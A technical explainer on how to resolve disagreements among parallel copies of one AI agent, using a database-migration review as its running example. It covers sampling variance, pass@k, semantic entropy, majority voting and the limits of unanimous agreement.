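# Adjudicating conflicting conclusions among parallel instances of one AI agent

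## Why copies of one model reach different conclusions

A developer can run a trained large language model in many sessions at once, each called a copy, or instance. All the copies have the same weights, the billions of numbers set in training that govern how the model responds to a given text. Many systems now run several copies on one problem, partly for speed and partly in the hope that some will catch what others miss. The copies often produce answers that cannot all be right, or plans that cannot all be carried out. Adjudication is any procedure that turns these conflicting results into one decision, or into a decision to ask somebody.

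Eight copies of one model share the same training, while eight engineers were each educated separately. Disagreement among the copies therefore needs explaining, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among the engineers.

As a running example, suppose an online shop keeps each customer's address in a single column of text. An engineer writes a database migration, a script that changes the layout of a live database. The script splits the addresses into new columns for street, city and postcode, then deletes the old column. Before running it, the engineer gives it to eight copies of a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files and running programs) and asks each copy whether to ship it. Five answer yes and three answer no. Two of the three report that a nightly billing job still reads the old column. The third predicts that the change will lock the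 customer table for several minutes.

The candidates are the two copies' verdicts. Each has a trajectory, the full record of that copy's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. One copy's verdict would not be enough for a job like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 63.9% on the company's internal database migration tasks, higher than the older OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same comparison.

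### Four sources of divergence

Random sampling is the plainest source. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the next word is "safe" with a probability of 60% and "risky" with a probability of 40%. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and as *T* approaches zero the probability of "safe" approaches 100%. Even then, two runs can differ slightly because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on which other requests the server is processing. Operators who want several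 distinct attempts keep the temperature high. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HEAVYSKILL*, ran 8 or 16 attempts at each problem at *T* = 1 and excluded only the less likely tokens from the draw.

Small chances of divergence add up over a long run. If a review involves twenty choices, and at each one the model takes its usual option 95% of the time and one particular alternative 5% of the time, two copies will match on all twenty only about 14% of the time. Most of these differences probably don't change the verdict, but some may, such as when one copy opens the billing code first and another starts with the tests.

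At that point the copies also have different contexts. A copy's context consists of its instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier steps. The copy that opened the billing code now has the nightly job in its context, while the copy that began with the tests may never come across it. The two are therefore judging different evidence, even though they started from identical inputs.

Copies often reach different conclusions because the operator gives them different evidence from the start. In an example from OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for its Agents API, two subagents (copies that a main agent starts and directs) each read the notes for a different software release. Release A adds a date filter to a search function and leaves existing queries working. Release B changes what an export function returns, so customers have to update their programs. If asked whether customers need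 to do anything, the copy that read about Release A would correctly answer no, and the copy that read about Release B would correctly answer yes.

Copies can also reach different conclusions because their contexts differ in length. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that noisy intermediate output can bury useful information, and that performance degrades as a conversation fills up with less relevant detail. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes a related problem, goal drift. An agent on a long run has to summarise its history to save space, and the summary can omit "don't do X" constraints. A copy that has lost the constraint "no downtime on weekdays" may approve a migration that a fresh copy rejects.

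Copies may also interpret the question differently. "Is this safe to ship?" might mean that no data goes missing, or that customers notice nothing while the script runs. Without clarification, each copy has to choose an interpretation, and eight copies may not all choose the same one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits on consequential decisions. That should help with the worst cases, but the eight copies could still make different unstated assumptions about smaller matters.

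Sometimes copies disagree because the operator gave them different instructions. The sample code in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for its Responses API assigns three reviewers to one proposed code change, one each for correctness, security and missing tests, and tells the main agent to "Reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings". Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* has a sample team in which one member plays devil's advocate. When a copy has been told to object, its objection is weak evidence until someone reads it. A milder version is to suggest different methods for the same question, as Wang and colleagues did in their instructions for parallel agents, which gave algebra and geometry as an example.

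The five-to-three split is informative if the eight copies had the same question, the same instructions and roughly the same evidence. But if the two copies that mention the billing job are the only ones that opened its code, the split matters very little, because those two have seen evidence that the other six have not.

None of the four sources of difference changes the model's weights. If training left the model with a mistaken idea of how this database locks its tables, all eight copies start with that idea, and so would any additional copy.

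### Facts, standards and plans

Whether the billing job reads the old column is a question of fact that someone can settle by reading the job's code. After that, the number of copies on each side no longer matters.

Now suppose the copies agree that the table will lock for four minutes at night but disagree about whether that is acceptable. If the shop has no rule about downtime, the copies are applying different standards, and more checking will not settle the disagreement because no file contains the answer. Someone with the authority to set the standard has to do so. A majority among the copies would show which standard the model tends to assume, but the shop may want a different one.

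Conflicts between plans are different. Suppose one copy proposes to delete the old column tonight, and another proposes to keep both columns for a month while the billing team catches up. Either plan could work, but the system fails if one agent carries out the first while another writes code that relies on the second. The copies can't compromise, because the column must be either kept or deleted. The system needs to choose one plan and have a way to hold every copy to it, and agreeing on a plan may matter more than choosing the better one.

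A single "do not ship" verdict can combine a factual claim about billing, a view about acceptable downtime and a rival schedule. It is usually better to break the eight verdicts into their separate claims before trying to resolve them, because a test that settles the billing question doesn't settle whether four minutes of downtime is acceptable.

### Where developers run copies in parallel

As of late 2026, parallel reasoning is an ordinary product feature. Google sells a parallel reasoning mode for its Gemini models called Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributed Deep Think's benchmark scores to exploring several hypotheses at once. In an earlier description quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Google said the mode generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers. A 2026 version is built on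 the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a setting, ultra, that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. The company compared it with a single agent on three tests:

| Test | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
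| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The gains are two or three points, and the setup uses more computing but finishes sooner. The gains cannot be attributed to adjudication alone, because agents in such a setup can also divide the work among themselves.

Research is a standard use of parallel agents. OpenAI recommends subagents for reading several sources in parallel and comparing hypotheses, and allows three to run at a time by default. Anthropic suggests that agents on a research team look into different aspects of a problem and then challenge each other's findings.

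Parallel agents are especially numerous in coding. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. When a wrong answer would be costly, a workflow can have agents attempt the problem independently and others try to break the result, continuing until the answers converge. The programmer Jarred Sumner used such workflows to translate Bun, a large software project, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, and the job took eleven days from first commit to merge. Each file had two reviewers, who could deadlock if they disagreed. Besides speeding up the work, separate contexts are meant to counter Claude's tendency, reported by Anthropic, to prefer its own findings when asked to verify them.

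The workers in these systems are usually copies of the same model. OpenAI's subagents all use the model named in the request. Anthropic says that teammates in Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, use the lead's model unless the user or the settings specify another.

### Pass@k and the selection gap

Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one is right, but does not identify which one. Three measures distinguish having a correct answer among the copies from selecting it, and an invented example with five problems and four copies is enough to show them. In this example, the system picks the most common answer.

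| Problem | Right answer | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | System picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 (right) |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 (right) |
| C | 30 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 36 | 30 (right) |
| D | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 (wrong) |
| E | 64 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 (wrong) |

Mean accuracy is the share of all individual answers that are right, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of *k* copies is right. All four copies are wrong only on problem E, so pass@4 is 80%. The system's own picks are right on three of the five problems, or 60%. The selection gap is pass@k minus the accuracy of the picks, which is 20 points here. It comes entirely from problem D, where copy 3 had the right answer but the system picked a different one. A better selection method could get D right, but no method of choosing among these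 candidates could get E right, because all four copies gave the same wrong answer.

Real gaps can be about as large. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 sixteen times on each problem in BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style mathematics questions. Mean accuracy was 70.1%. The most frequent answer was right on 73.0% of problems, while at least one of the sixteen answers was right on 91.0% (pass@16), a selection gap of 18 points.

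Problem E also has real counterparts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would solve about 96% of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). The actual figure is lower, as one would expect if some tasks are beyond the model, so that a fresh copy fails where the last one did. On the same test, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so almost no task was beyond that model.

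Pass@k overstates a system's ability when there are few possible answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, a small model in the same study by Wang and colleagues had a mean accuracy of 49.0% and a pass@16 of 89.9%. Sixteen random guesses per question would reach about 99%. The migration is a more extreme case because there are only two possible verdicts and the copies have produced both. If one is correct, the engineer already has it, and the remaining problem is to determine which one it is.

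### The order of work

The engineer with eight reviews should start with the easiest step, finding out what the copies disagree about and whether they looked at the same things. If they did, and the question has a short answer, counting votes takes almost no extra work. Researchers call this self-consistency when the system samples one model several times and takes the most frequent answer. A check from outside the copies, such as a trial run of the migration on a duplicate of the database, is better evidence than any vote count. Where no such check exists, another model call can read the candidates and choose between them or write a new answer, or the copies can read each other's arguments and revise. Numerical estimates, and judgments that depend on one another, should be combined rather than chosen between. When plans conflict, the copies should coordinate before any of them starts to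 act. Since the last line of this script deletes a column, somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the system to run it, or whether that decision belongs to the engineer.

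## Measuring a disagreement and finding its cause

The engineer receives eight prose reviews of the migration, each worded differently. Before counting how many agree, the engineer has to decide when two reviews give the same answer.

### Making the answers comparable

Short answers only need normalising. A script strips out spaces and units, turns "1/2" and "0.5" into the same number, and reduces "The answer is (B)" to "B". Careless matching creates disagreements that don't exist. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) checked 52 cases in which an agent took much the same steps every time on a hard question and a scoring program marked its answer wrong. In about 30% of them the answer was right. One agent, for instance, had written "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Outputs that contain no valid answer can also create false disagreements. In *Reasoning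 Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until Althoubi removed the outputs that matched none of the options.

The usual test of whether two free-text answers are equivalent is two-way entailment, meaning that each answer entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their program compared each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. For each comparison, it gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and had it judge whether each answer entailed the other. An answer that passed in both directions joined the group, and an answer that matched no group started a new one. The prompt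 has to include the question because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but is a complete answer to "What is the capital of France?"

Under the strict two-way rule, the program would put "Don't ship, because the billing job reads the old column" and "Don't ship" in separate groups, because the first entails the second but not the reverse. That is right if the engineer wants to compare reasons, but if only the verdict matters, the two answers belong together. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where this strictness led the program to separate "1998" from "1 October 1998" as launch dates for a television service, which made the model look uncertain when its answers were compatible.

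*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a method that avoids the entailment calls by grouping answers according to their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near one another. Any such method risks placing two reviews close together when they differ only by a "not".

Two long reviews can agree on some claims and disagree on others. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies written by GPT-4, so they split the biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. The engineer can do the same by turning "the billing job reads the old column" into "Which jobs read the old column?" and asking all eight copies. The answers would show whether the five copies that voted to ship deny the billing problem or never looked into it.

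### Vote share and entropy

Once the answers are in groups, the vote share of each group is its size divided by the number of copies. For "ship" it is 5/8, or 62.5%. Entropy expresses the spread over all the groups as one number:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here *p_c* is the vote share of group *c*. The entropy is 0 bits if all the copies agree and 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, if they split evenly between two. A five-to-three split gives 0.95 bits.

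Semantic entropy is this quantity computed over groups of answers with the same meaning. In their main version, Farquhar and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens. They also tested a version that only counts answers, as in the formula above, and it worked about as well. An operator can use the counting version even when the provider hides the probabilities.

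The result depends heavily on the grouping:

| How the engineer groups the reviews | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | eight groups of 1 | 3.00 bits |
| By verdict and main objection | 5, 2, 1 | 1.30 bits |
| By verdict | 5, 3 | 0.95 bits |

Entropy adds nothing to the vote share when there are only two groups. When there can be more, it can distinguish cases in which the leading answer has the same share. Suppose the most popular answer has four votes out of eight. If the other four copies all agree on a second answer, the entropy is 1 bit, and if each gives a different answer, it is 2 bits. An even split between two answers suggests two readings of the question or two sets of evidence, while scattered answers look more like guessing, though neither pattern proves its cause.

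Eight copies also give only a rough estimate of the fraction that would answer "ship" if thousands ran on the same inputs. Having seen five out of eight, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that this fraction is between about 25% and 92%, so the majority could easily be the other way. Even if all eight had answered "ship", the interval would extend down to 63%. For an even split, narrowing the interval to ten points either side takes about a hundred copies. These figures assume that the copies had the same inputs. If the operator gave them different files, there is no single fraction to estimate.

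### How well disagreement predicts error

An operator would like to treat disagreement as a warning that the leading answer is wrong. Researchers usually score such warnings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the copies disagreed more on a randomly chosen question the model got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

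Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question from six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The score varied by subject. For Falcon-7B, one of the models they used, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* reports 0.67 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD and 0.83 on biomedical questions.

In later tests, comparing answers also worked better than asking the model how sure it was. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, took ten answers per question from GPT-4o. On school mathematics problems, agreement among the answers scored 0.82, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.66. The gap was smaller on general-knowledge questions, at 0.69 against 0.64.

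Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, make agreement harder to interpret. Althoubi tested eight open models with eight answers per question, and entropy over the answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model. Two of the models, from the Qwen3 family, allowed a cleaner comparison because their reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, they made fewer mistakes, but the mistakes were more alike. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49%, and it rose in all ten comparisons. Agreement also became a slightly worse guide, with its AUROC for the smaller model falling from 0.87 to 0.81 on the four tests outside that set.

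*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is more pessimistic about agreement as a sign of correctness. It analyzes 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate computing course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was never above 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, the full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the questions. Its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, compared with 52% of all the questions, so high agreement there was almost no evidence that an answer was right. In a smaller check on Claude models, high-agreement answers were wrong less often, but still 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That check had only 48 questions, and some GPQA answer keys may be wrong.

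Part of the difficulty is guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *K* of questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. A lucky guess looks exactly like an unlucky one, so Althoubi derives a ceiling on the AUROC of any signal taken from the model's own output:

ceiling = K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

For a yes-or-no question like the one about the migration, *c* is 0.5. If the model is right 75% of the time, *K* is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.83 for any measure of disagreement among the copies.

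Two copies of an agent can also disagree in the steps they take, even when they reach the same answer. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Depending on the model, ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. Models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when there were at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% when there were four or more. Using measures of this kind to detect failures gave an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, and up to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Hard questions explain part of the link, because they produce both varied behaviour and wrong answers. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained for three models and disappeared for Claude.

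Even so, the agents' behaviour was more informative than their stated confidence. In a comparison on 100 questions, consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55, which is about chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that in runs of up to 50 steps, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

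*Last Step Matters* (2026) suggests that measuring disagreement early and stopping the doubtful runs works poorly for long research tasks, because agents often abandon one line of search for another. Low confidence halfway through can belong to a path that the agent later drops. The engineer should therefore compare finished reviews.

### Finding the cause

To decide what to do about a disagreement between copies, the engineer needs to find its cause. An easy way to start is to compare two trajectories side by side and find the first step where they differ. Mehta found that trajectories diverged at the second step on about half of the tasks given to Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The first difference may not have affected the verdict, so to find the one that did, the engineer has to vary one thing at a time.

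The engineer can rerun the review by giving ten fresh copies the context one approving copy had before it began to weigh the verdict, and asking them to finish from there. The engineer can then do the same with the context of a copy that found the billing job. Each transcript should end before the original copy states a conclusion, since the fresh copies would probably repeat it.

Suppose nine of the ten copies say "ship" from the first context and only one of ten from the second. The pooled verdicts are ten against ten, or 1 bit of entropy. Within each context the split is nine to one, or 0.47 bits. The standard way to divide up the total is

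total entropy = average entropy within a context + entropy due to the difference between contexts

so 0.53 bits, a little over half the disagreement, goes with the context. The rest is random sampling. Had both contexts produced about six votes to four, sampling would explain nearly everything, and there would be little point in studying why any one copy voted as it did. With ten reruns per context these figures are rough, but the engineer only needs to know which part is large.

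If the context matters, the next step is to give the approving copies the billing job's code and see whether they change their verdict. It is better to give them the file than the other copy's conclusion, because a copy may defer to a confident statement without checking it. If the approving copies change their verdict, they were missing evidence. If they read the code and still approve, they either interpret it differently or don't regard a broken billing job as a reason to stop. The engineer should also give the objecting copy the evidence the approving copies saw, in case one of them found something that answers the objection, such as a commit that retires the job next week.

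Nan and colleagues ran a similar test in which the model lacked knowledge rather than files. They gave a second model the first model's ten conflicting answers to a question and had it name the fact or concept the answers lacked. A web search supplied a short passage on that subject, and the first model tried again. On physics questions where GPT-4o had been very uncertain, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. Llama 3 8B improved much less, from 28% to 35%. When they checked 40 of the questions by hand, 23 answers were still wrong even with the passage, mostly because of mistakes in logic or long calculations. So a copy that keeps its answer after seeing new evidence may be reasoning badly about that evidence. It is also hard to tell exactly how much of the gain came from the missing fact, because a web passage may contain other information.

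Restating the task can show whether copies disagree because they interpret it differently. Nan and colleagues give the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some copies answer Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen. Borden held the office until July of that year, when Meighen took over, so both groups know the history and differ only over what "in 1920" means.

Two useful ways to restate a question are to paraphrase it and to clarify it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes writing several paraphrases, collecting one answer to each and grouping the answers by meaning. If the verdict changes with the wording, it was never very secure. A clarification removes an ambiguity by fixing one reading. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives instructions for writing at least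 two clarified versions of each ambiguous question, without including possible answers or turning it into a yes-or-no question. "Is this safe to ship?" might become "Which scheduled jobs will fail once the old column is gone?" and "For how many minutes will customers be unable to place orders?" If the copies agree on the answers to both, they disagreed before because they had read the original question differently.

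In practice, the separation is imperfect. Nan and colleagues had a model label each disagreement as ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both, and then clarified all the questions. For Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous questions, entropy fell by 37% where the label was ambiguity and by 24% where it was a knowledge gap. The larger fall for ambiguity was expected, but a clearer question evidently also helps a model that lacks knowledge. For GPT-3.5 on another set, the two falls were closer, at 28% and 24%. A fall in entropy after clarification is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity unless it is large.

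If the copies had different roles, the engineer can rerun them with identical instructions, or swap their roles while keeping the evidence the same. If a verdict changes with the role, the role caused it. An objection that a copy raises under security instructions but not under neutral ones may still point to a real flaw that the other copies had no reason to look for.

### Using the reasons as well as the verdicts

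Sometimes an operator wants copies with different instructions because the question involves values and has several legitimate points of view. Michał Wawer and Jarosław Chudziak studied this in content moderation. They prompted five copies of one model to decide whether to keep or remove each comment, with one each focusing on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy gave a verdict and its reasons.

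Their method then measures how similar the reasons are, using embeddings, and combines that similarity with the verdicts to sort each comment into one of four states. Several people had already rated each comment, so Wawer and Chudziak could check how much people had disagreed in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommended responses come from *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), which covered 600 comments. The human figures come from *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), which used 1,000 comments and counted four matching verdicts out of five as agreement.

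| Reasons | Verdicts | Recommended response | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Accept, and keep the different explanations | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | Accept | 0.59 |
| Different | Disagree | Look for more context | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | Ask a person | 0.81 |

The last row is based on the idea that copies probably weigh the same considerations differently if they describe a comment the same way but reach opposite verdicts. For example, one comment accused an unnamed "these people" of destroying everything "we" had built. All the copies noticed the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context, but those concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove the comment, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it. More facts might not settle the disagreement, although Wawer and Chudziak admit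 it would help to know who "these people" were.

The four states identified the comments on which people disagreed most with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five votes and 0.67 for semantic entropy over ten answers. The gain is modest and depends on the prompts. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five copies identical instructions, the four states lost their advantage over measuring the difference in reasons. The method will therefore probably add little for an engineer with eight identically instructed copies.

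The studies also measure whether people disagree, not whether a verdict is correct, and a written reason may be a justification produced after the choice. The advice in the table's second row, simply to accept verdicts that copies reach for similar reasons, looks doubtful too. People found those comments fairly contentious, much more so than comments where the copies agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 comments where the copies agreed for similar reasons, but on this evidence agreement for different reasons seems safer.

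### When all the copies agree and are wrong

Every measure so far works only if the copies differ somewhere. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, show what happens when they don't. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of almost 11,000 Americans who had taken part in election surveys, with details such as age, gender, education and ideology. They asked it to predict how each person had voted in the presidential election of 2012, 2016 or 2020, and ran it five times on each profile.

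Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for between 99.3% and 99.6% of people, depending on the election, but its accuracy was about 85% at best. Some error is unavoidable because two people with the same profile can vote differently. But a model that reflected its own uncertainty would then have split its five votes on many of the profiles. For nearly all the people Claude got wrong, the vote share was 100% and the entropy was zero.

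Claude also predicted too few Democratic votes among men in every election, by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Combining five runs instead of using one did not significantly change the error for the worst-predicted racial or ethnic group. But when Qi and colleagues left gender out of the 2020 profiles, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42%, from 10.7 points to 6.2, with no significant loss of accuracy. Leaving out race increased the largest error for a racial group by about half. The model used each detail in a fixed way, and rerunning it on the same profile only repeated this.

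Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of failure in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning as the model's default answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the samples varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop is nearly inevitable, because when every copy gives the same wrong answer, counting the answers shows no more disagreement than it would for a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues had said in 2024 that their method would not catch such errors.

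Better models may not remove the problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes and found that the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors were unanimous. Mehta's agents fit that pattern, with 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors coming on tasks where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for the weaker Llama model. These models are all older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better, but the trend is a reason to stay cautious.

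The underlying problem is that every rerun uses the same weights. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* compares several slightly retrained versions of a model to estimate how much of the model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or novel situation as a possible warning sign.

A unanimous result therefore needs the same tests as a split one. Ding shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, which should not affect a model that can identify the correct answer. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every ordering in only 35% of 48 cases, compared with 56% for the full GPT-4.1 model, so some of the agreement had been on an option's position in the list.

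If all eight reviewers had approved the migration, the engineer could instead duplicate the code, add a job that plainly reads the old column, and have the reviewers check it again. If they still approved, their agreement would have little to do with the code. The engineer could also ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 science questions that both got wrong.

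## Taking a vote among the copies

If the engineer has checked that all eight copies answered the same question from much the same evidence, and they still disagree, the easiest way to settle it is to take the most common answer. A vote is usually a few percentage points more accurate than a single copy, and sometimes much more. Adding more copies stops helping fairly soon, because a vote can only identify the answer the model gives most often.

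### Self-consistency and ties

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of voting. At the time, a model usually wrote out its reasoning once, choosing the most probable token at every step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. They expected this to help because correct solutions can reach the same answer by different routes, while mistaken solutions are less likely to agree. With PaLM-540B, a Google model, accuracy on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. On a test of common sense, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

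The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but not a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer given by only 20% of copies still wins if the other 80% all give different ones. On a yes-or-no question, all the mistaken copies give the same answer, so the right answer needs a majority. That makes "Is this safe to ship?" a poor question to vote on. "Which scheduled jobs will fail?" is a better one because mistaken copies can give different answers.

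Eight copies can also tie. If the system settles ties on a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, an even number of copies is exactly as accurate as one copy fewer, so the engineer's eighth copy doesn't make the vote more accurate. With copies that are right 60% of the time, one copy and two copies both score 60%, and three and four both score 64.8%. Researchers who need a repeatable result use a fixed rule instead. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took whichever tied option came first in the alphabet, and found that choosing at random would have changed the results only in the third decimal place. For a single important decision, it is better to treat a tied question as still open.

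### Condorcet's theorem and the most common answer

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two possible answers, and that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a majority that is right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches zero.

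Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a lower bound on how fast this happens when *p* is above one half:

probability of a correct majority ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

For 101 voters who are each right 65% of the time, the lower bound on the majority's chance of being right is 98.9%, and the exact figure is 99.9%. With more than two possible answers, each voter must be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

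Copies of one model meet a version of the independence condition, because one copy's random draws on a given question do not affect another's. But the assumption that *p* is the same for every question fails. The model is usually right on some questions and usually makes the same mistake on others. Running more copies on one question only gives a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer. With enough copies, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

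Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit on voting the modal ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They measured it on a public log in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting among about 64 attempts raised this to 45%, and adding more attempts hardly changed it, although at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems. The model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most attempts were wrong but their wrong answers differed.

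When the model's most common answer is wrong, adding copies makes the outcome worse, because a single copy has some chance of giving the right answer but a large vote almost never will. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of problems the model produced the right answer at least once, but the vote chose a more frequent wrong answer.

Bahuguna found that voting can make a right answer less likely on most of a test's questions and still raise the average score. He took 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models. Voting was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting can gain more on one question than it can lose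 on another. If a wrong answer is the most common one, the right answer must have a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most common one at 30%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 70 points. For Qwen, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 66.

These are weak models on hard questions. Althoubi's eight open models were much stronger on 500 competition mathematics problems, where voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors expected from a single answer. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a problem that a model usually got right. The GPT-5 runs on BeyondAIME described earlier gained about three points from voting among sixteen copies.

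### A worked example

A hypothetical set of yes-or-no questions illustrates why adding more copies to a vote eventually stops improving accuracy. On 70% of the questions, each copy is right with probability 0.8. On the other 30%, the model has a misconception, and each copy is right with probability 0.3. One copy therefore scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% on average.

With five copies, the majority is right if at least three are. The probability of that is 94.2% on the easier questions and 16.3% on the others, so the overall score is 0.7 × 94.2% + 0.3 × 16.3% = 70.8%. The table below shows the same calculation for other numbers of copies, and its last column shows what Condorcet's theorem would predict if every copy had an independent 65% chance of being right on every question.

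| Copies | Easier questions | Misconceptions | All questions | Prediction at a uniform 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 71.5% | 85.1% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 99.9% |
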